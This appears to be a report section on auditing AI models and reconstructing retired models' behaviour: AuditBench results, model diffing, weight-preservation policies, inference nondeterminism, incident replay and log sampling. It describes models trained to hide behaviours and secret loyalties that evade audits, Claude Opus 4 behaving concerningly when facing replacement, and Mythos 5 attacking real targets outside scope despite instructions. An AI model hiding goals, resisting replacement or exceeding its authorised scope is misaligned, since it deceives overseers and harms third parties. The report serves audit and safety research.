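*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of auditing methods. The researchers deliberately trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and had ten guesses per attempt.

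| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus an intervention on internal activity meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The best result came from questioning alone, without access to the model's internals, and it depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The 58.0% includes a rate of 86.6% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and were given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. For models that had learned it from example conversations and were given the stronger kind, the advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared. Tools that examine a model's internals helped a little with the first group, raising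 the average from 40.2% to 46.9%.

The internal tools in this test examined only the altered model, without comparing it with the original Llama, so the results don't show that questioning works better than model diffing. In the test on 33 models, the agent had such a comparison and easily beat questioning, but those models were unusually easy to read. A fairer test would give investigators both the AuditBench models and the original, whose weights are public.

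Questioning can also fail completely. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to secretly favour a particular party under certain conditions. Auditors using five fixed questioning techniques never detected the loyalty, even when they knew the conditions that activated it. The auditors had modest success once they knew whom the models favoured.

Comparing two versions might help here, because the auditor doesn't have to guess the right question. But a loyalty that affects the model's activity only in rare situations would barely change the average activity over ordinary web text. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the crosscoder to narrow fine-tuning, where the change is small compared with everything the two models share.

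### From a difference to an explanation

Suppose Alder compares its March and April models and finds a feature that is active before short answers and is stronger in April. This comparison only describes a difference between the models. If strengthening the feature in the March model shortens its answers, Alder also has evidence that the feature affects answer length.

It should then try removing the feature from the April model, because the two tests can give different results. In the backdoor experiment, activating one feature was enough to cause the behaviour, but the researchers had to switch off at least ten to stop it. A successful intervention at one layer also does not show that the update changed that layer, as Sharma and Trivedi point out about their own stitching experiments.

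These tests would not show whether the brevity reward or the new examples had strengthened the feature. The comparison would also miss the sentence Alder deleted from the system prompt, unless someone ran each model with the prompt it had in use. The weights do not contain Alder's reasons for wanting shorter answers.

Guessing the training data from a difference in behaviour is risky even when the difference is obvious. The agent that examined the cat-loving model got full marks for identifying the preference, but it wrongly concluded that the developers had fine-tuned the model on content about cats and pets, when the training data consisted entirely of sequences of numbers. As with OpenAI's goblins, finding the source would require the training records.

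## How can a retired model's behaviour be reproduced or reconstructed?

Investigators can directly compare two versions of a closed model only if the developer kept the old one. The developer can then run the old weights again, as OpenAI did when it rolled back GPT-4o, though the results may still differ from what users saw at the time. Without the old weights, investigators have to rely on saved outputs and documents, or build an imitation.

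### Promises to keep old weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives four reasons. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and researchers can learn by comparing old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 behaved in concerning ways when it faced replacement and had no ethical way to resist. Anthropic hopes a gentler retirement process will make such behaviour less likely. The company also thinks models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, which it calls its most speculative reason.

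The programmer Simon Willison called the argument from model welfare science fiction but fully supported archiving weights. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who quotes him in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, knew of no other AI company that had gone as far as Anthropic. He also points out that Anthropic's promise to keep the weights would end if the company ceased to exist, and suggests arranging for someone else to take them over.

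In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom objects that the promise has no exceptions. Anthropic might discover, months after release, that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Deleting the weights could then be the safest choice, because thieves might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. One reader replied that researchers could keep such weights offline for a limited time and study how the danger arose. That seems a better default, because deletion would destroy the best evidence about the model, but Anthropic's promise doesn't provide for either course.

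OpenAI's retirement policy contains no promise to keep weights, though this does not mean that the company deletes them. Anthropic promises customers 60 days' notice of a retirement. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but warns that previews may disappear after about two weeks. In practice, OpenAI announced the shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead, in October 2026. Customers' fine-tuned versions shut down along with the models they came from.

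Companies that publish their weights, such as DeepSeek and Meta, have less need for a preservation policy, since anyone can keep a copy. Anthropic is unlikely to do the same, because publishing its weights would give away trade secrets, as Mowshowitz notes, and the company could never withdraw them.

### Keeping a model and letting people use it

When Anthropic retires a model, its API rejects requests for it, whether or not the weights are archived. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, is an exception. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still choose it in the chat product, and developers can apply for API access, which the company says it will grant liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers found its character unusual, and has not promised continued access to other retired models.

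OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o shows that access can also depend on the product. When OpenAI dropped the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested and the company quickly brought it back. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026 but kept it in the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The API alias that had followed the ChatGPT version, `chatgpt-4o-latest`, was scheduled for removal four days later. The GPT-4o snapshots due to be shut down in January 2027 date from August and November 2024, so researchers who use them to study the flattery of April 2025 are testing models from at least five months earlier.

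Anthropic justifies retirement by saying that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. Mowshowitz splits this cost into two parts. Engineers have to keep each old model compatible with the company's current systems, and the company either keeps a copy loaded on expensive chips or makes customers wait while one loads. He doesn't know how large either part is.

The cost of running a retired model depends heavily on how quickly users need access to it. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, which take up 2 terabytes. At $25 per terabyte per month, storage costs $600 a year. Keeping one copy constantly loaded on 16 chips that rent for $3 an hour each costs roughly $420,000 a year, while loading it for one day a month costs about $14,000 a year.

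Occasional sessions could therefore meet many researchers' needs cheaply if the researchers submitted their prompts in advance. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* made a similar suggestion but added that installing the old software might be the harder part. Monthly sessions would not help people who want to talk to an old model every day, and these users complain most when it is retired.

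### Why the same weights can give different answers

Suppose Alder kept its March weights and now loads them into its April system. The answers will probably be shorter than in March, because the system prompt no longer tells the model to explain thoroughly and the reasoning budget is a quarter smaller. A newer filter may also block replies the March system would have sent. If the model can search the web, it will find today's pages, which may include articles about its own past behaviour.

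Alder would therefore need to have kept the rest of the March system, including its tool definitions, sampling settings and serving software. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which changing only the serving software shifted benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. Anthropic's preservation promise mentions only the weights and a report that includes interviews with the model about its development and use.

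A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when the software is unchanged, and random sampling is only part of the reason. Commercial APIs give varying answers even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this variation, because the seed controls only the choice of token, not the arithmetic that produces the probabilities.

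The arithmetic varies because the software divides long sums among a chip's processors differently depending on the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together. It may split one sum into 16 parts to keep the processors busy when there is a single request, but give each whole sum to one processor when there are 64. The different order of additions changes the rounding, which can affect which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs.

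After one different token, the rest of the answer may go another way. If rounding changes one token in 1,000, an answer of 500 tokens has a 39% chance of diverging at some point:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

A customer's answers vary because the number of other customers changes, and with it the batch in which a request is processed. Before September 2025, many engineers blamed these differences on processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that this is usually not the cause. A typical run of a language model contains no additions whose order depends on which processor finishes first (quoted in Willison, 2025), so the same batch gives the same result every time.

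In one experiment, a company asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

The company then rewrote three kinds of operation (matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation) so that each adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With these batch-invariant operations, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the resulting slowdown at about 61.5%, and reports that the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, reduced it to about 34%.

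Making one request's output repeatable can also slow down other requests. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), adding a single such request forced the whole batch onto slower operations, and the server's throughput fell by 56%. The paper proposes running everything at normal speed, then checking only the requests that need repeatable output and going back to correct any tokens that differ.

Repeatability depends on more than these operations. Servers save time by storing and reusing the results they computed for the start of a prompt, which changes how many tokens they process at once. *Same Request, Different Answer* shows that this reuse can alter an answer even when the server handles one request at a time. *Vosti* (2026) therefore argues that engineers have to control the scheduler and the stored results too.

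The slowdown from making output repeatable has since shrunk. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the fast operations and fixes only the few values that would otherwise make the software switch between them. On two open models, the system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing repeatable modes. Slower serving is therefore becoming a weaker reason for not offering repeatable output.

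Even with the old weights, an investigator cannot reproduce the exact answer that an ordinary server gave a customer in 2024, because nobody recorded which other requests were processed in the same batch. They can still generate many answers and estimate how often each kind occurs. They can also run the old transcript through the model and calculate the probability of each token, which would show whether the model could plausibly have written it.

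### Replaying an incident

Investigators can learn more from a preserved model than from a transcript, because they can change one thing and run the model again. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did this after an incident in July 2026 in which models it was testing on cybersecurity tasks took unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how staff noticed unusual data leaving their research systems and then examined what the models had done.

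The logs were good evidence of the actions. A passage quoted by Willison gives 19 cases across 122 test attempts, and AISI knows of no harm from any of these cases. But AISI was uncertain how far Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, had recognised that its targets were real. In its written reasoning, the model described them as simulated, which could have been an honest mistake.

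Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for AISI:

1. They took the incident transcript up to a point just before a key action and condensed it into a summary, as the original software did whenever a task grew too long.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.
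3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access made up the results of its actions.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the action was in scope and would harm anyone.

With about four additions, the model usually answered that the action would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when carrying out the task, it went ahead in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. These repeated runs show, as a single transcript could not, that missing information can't fully explain what the model did in July.

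Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same test on other models, and most of them also went ahead in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers separate incidents, and its investigators also edited a transcript and reran it.

Replay has its own weaknesses. A model may notice that its surroundings are simulated and behave differently, and Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study for that reason. They suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reasoning its way to whatever conclusion let it finish a task, but they lacked the training records to check. They also had access that a customer would not, including the model's full reasoning and the option to switch off its cybersecurity filters, as in the original test. Mythos 5 was still in service. If Anthropic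 had retired it, AISI would have needed the company's help to repeat the incident.

### What remains when the weights are gone

Without the weights, or enough published siblings to calculate them from, investigators have five main sources of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | What the system said in real use, and how often, if the sample is representative | Too many complaints and memorable answers, too few chats that users deleted |
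| Stored benchmark outputs | Answers to fixed questions under known settings | Only what testers thought to ask |
| Archived documentation | Dates, prompts, intended behaviour and reported scores | The developer's own view, mostly from launch |
| A model retrained from the recipe | Whether the recipe tends to produce a behaviour | Quirks that differ from the original's |
| A substitute trained on old outputs | Likely style, and answers to familiar kinds of question | Good imitation of style, poor imitation of knowledge and rare behaviour |

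Stored outputs are far more useful than stored scores. Chen and colleagues could correct their misleading programming score for GPT-4 only because they had kept its answers.

Researchers can create such an archive during the notice period. Suppose they send the model 10,000 varied prompts, 100 times each, and the answers average 500 tokens. The resulting 500 million tokens would cost $5,000 at $10 per million. Researchers would then have a million answers to examine for behaviour that nobody had thought to look for, and the archive would contain no private conversations. The archive won't help with questions that only occur to someone later, and its answers may not reflect how the model behaved in long conversations.

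Documentation is most reliable for dates and developers' intentions. Under the EU's voluntary code, developers keep old editions of their documentation for ten years after a model's release, and anyone can save a public system prompt. But a document that describes a model as honest is evidence that the developer wanted it to be honest, not that it was. Anthropic's interviews with retiring models also need caution. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement when Anthropic staff asked, while some users quoted by Mowshowitz reported distress in their conversations with it. Mowshowitz doubts that either version is the "real" one, since the model may adapt to whoever is asking.

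### What 300 clean responses can show

Suppose investigators have 300 logged responses from a retired model, chosen at random from everything it wrote in its last month. They read them all and find no instance of some behaviour, such as encouraging a user to stop taking medicine. If the behaviour's true rate was p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. They look for the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

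(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a behaviour appears in none of 300 responses from a retired model, researchers can say with 95% confidence that its rate was below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of responses. The calculation doesn't show that the rate was zero, and a rate of 0.5% would still be serious for a product with millions of users.

The bound also depends on how the investigators got the responses and read them:

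- If the 300 responses came from 30 conversations of ten each, and the behaviour tends to affect a whole conversation or none of it, the sample is more like 30 observations. The bound rises to about 9.5%.
- If reviewers recognise only 60% of the instances they read, the bound rises to about 1.7%.
- If the behaviour occurs only in a rare situation, the sample may hardly cover it. Suppose 1% of responses come from sessions that have been idle for an hour, like the ones in which the Claude Code bug appeared. About three of the 300 would be of this kind, and three clean responses are compatible with a rate of up to 63% in those sessions.

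This bound does not apply if the 300 responses came from complaints. Suppose a model wrote a million responses, of which 20,000 were flattering and 500 were rude. Users report one rude answer in ten but only one flattering answer in 10,000, because most people enjoy flattery. The complaints file then contains 50 rude answers and two flattering ones, although flattery was 40 times as common. By chance, the file could have contained no flattering answers, and even 300 complaints about rudeness would not show how common flattery was.

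Selected logs can still be used to estimate how often a behaviour occurred if the developer recorded how it selected them. For example, a company might keep all of the 1,000 responses that its filter flagged and a random 1% of the 99,000 that it did not. If 50 of the flagged responses and two of the 990 unflagged ones show the behaviour, each of those two represents 100 unflagged responses. The estimate is 50 + 200 = 250 out of 100,000, or 0.25%. Simply counting the stored responses would give 52 out of 1,990, or 2.6%, about ten times as high. The estimate is still imprecise, because 200 of the 250 are extrapolated from two responses.

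Large archives are also hard to search. When Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, it first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and those contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for web addresses and similar signs, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring only to the extent that the scan would have flagged any other such incident and Claude would have recognised it.

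### Keeping logs and protecting privacy

The most useful logs for studying a retired model also record people's private lives. This conflict between preserving evidence and protecting privacy reached court in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI. The newspaper and other publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and worried that it was disappearing as users deleted their chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

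OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them, including those of people with no connection to the case. Customers on its Enterprise plan and API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were exempt. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to users, but the court upheld it. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, though the company still had to hold what it had already saved.

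The parties then fought over a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The court ordered OpenAI to give the sample to the publishers' lawyers with identifying details removed, and a district judge confirmed the order in January 2026. OpenAI argued that nearly all of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. That is probably true, but a set chosen for its relevance couldn't show how common a behaviour was, as a random sample can.

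The rarer the behaviour, the larger the sample investigators need. About 300 conversations without the behaviour are enough to show that its rate is below 1%, but showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Copying out whole articles may well be that rare. A random sample of surviving chats is also biased if the content of chats affected which ones users deleted. For example, someone who got a disturbing answer about their health might be especially likely to delete it.

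A developer could reduce the conflict by deciding in advance what to keep. It might store a small random sample of conversations with names removed, let only approved researchers see the sample, and delete all other conversations on schedule. Removing names is not enough to protect privacy, because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses in detail. Some investigators instead use conversations that people agreed to share. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from people who got free access in return for sharing them. These people knew that others would read their chats, so they may have avoided the subjects on which investigators most need evidence.

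### Retraining from the recipe

If the developer kept the data, code and settings but lost the weights, it could train the model again. Retraining could in principle produce an exact copy, but only if it reproduced every rounding error and random choice in the original run. Otherwise the result would be a different model trained with the same data, code and settings.

Two models trained the same way can have nearly the same average scores but behave very differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random choices. On the standard test, all the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On questions that swapped subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor",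 their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

A developer that retrained just one of these models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the original handled such questions. Retraining several would better show how much the behaviour varies. If ten out of ten show the same fault, the recipe probably caused it in the original too. If three do, the original may or may not have had it, and only old outputs can show whether it did.

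Retraining is better suited to finding out why a model behaved as it did. OpenAI could test its explanation of GPT-4o's flattery by training several models with the thumbs-up reward and several without it. Saved transcripts cannot replace this test. Outsiders can rarely run it on a closed model because they lack the training recipe, and the cost would rule it out for the largest models anyway.

### Training a substitute on old outputs

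An investigator with many saved conversations from the retired model could instead fine-tune an available model on them to answer as the retired one did. The substitute will answer any new question, which is useful but can mislead, because its answer to a question unlike those in the saved conversations comes mostly from the model the investigator started with.

Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters judged the imitations to be about as good as ChatGPT. In more careful tests, the imitations closed little or none of the gap between the original open model and ChatGPT on tasks with few examples in the training data. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its factual knowledge. Imitations built on today's open models would give better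 answers because those models start with far more knowledge, but they would not necessarily give the retired model's answers or repeat its mistakes.

Rare behaviour is even harder to copy. If a model behaved dangerously in an average of one in 10,000 responses, a set of 5,000 saved responses has about a 61% chance of containing no example, in which case the substitute would have nothing to imitate. The substitute might also behave dangerously because of causes unrelated to the original's.

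The investigator can check a substitute by testing it on logs left out of its training. They might train it on 9,000 conversations and measure how well it predicts the old model's replies in the other 1,000. A good result would justify using the substitute for similar questions, such as estimating how long the old model's answers to customer complaints would have been. But if the logs contain no conversations with suicidal users, the investigator could not use that result to support testimony about what the old model would have told one.

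### Studying earlier states of open models

When a developer publishes checkpoints from throughout training, investigators can run earlier states of the model directly. Ai2 does this for its Olmo models. Anyone can download and test a checkpoint such as `stage1-step140000-tokens294B`, whose name gives the stage of training, the number of steps and the amount of text processed so far. Ai2 has also published versions saved after supervised fine-tuning and after later stages of post-training, so a researcher who finds flattery in the finished assistant can check which stage introduced it.

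Even with many checkpoints, a researcher can quickly find where a behaviour began. Suppose a model has 1,000 checkpoints, and the last one repeats a false claim that the first does not. The researcher tests the middle checkpoint to see which half of the run contains the change, then repeats the process on that half. Ten tests are enough to find the two neighbouring checkpoints between which the claim appeared, as long as it appeared only once and stayed. If it came and went, the researcher would have to test many more checkpoints.

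If a model makes a claim at one checkpoint but not at an earlier one, researchers can look at the text it processed between the two. If they suspect a particular set of documents, they can restart training from the earlier checkpoint without those documents and see whether the claim still appears. This repeats only a thousandth of the training run.

A checkpoint from halfway through training differs from a finished model trained on half as much text, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which lets the weights settle and improves the model's scores. A mid-run checkpoint was saved before this step, so it may seem to lack an ability that a short period of training at a lower rate would bring out. It also never served users, so someone studying how the public experienced an Olmo model needs the released version and the prompt used with it, just as they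 would for a closed model.
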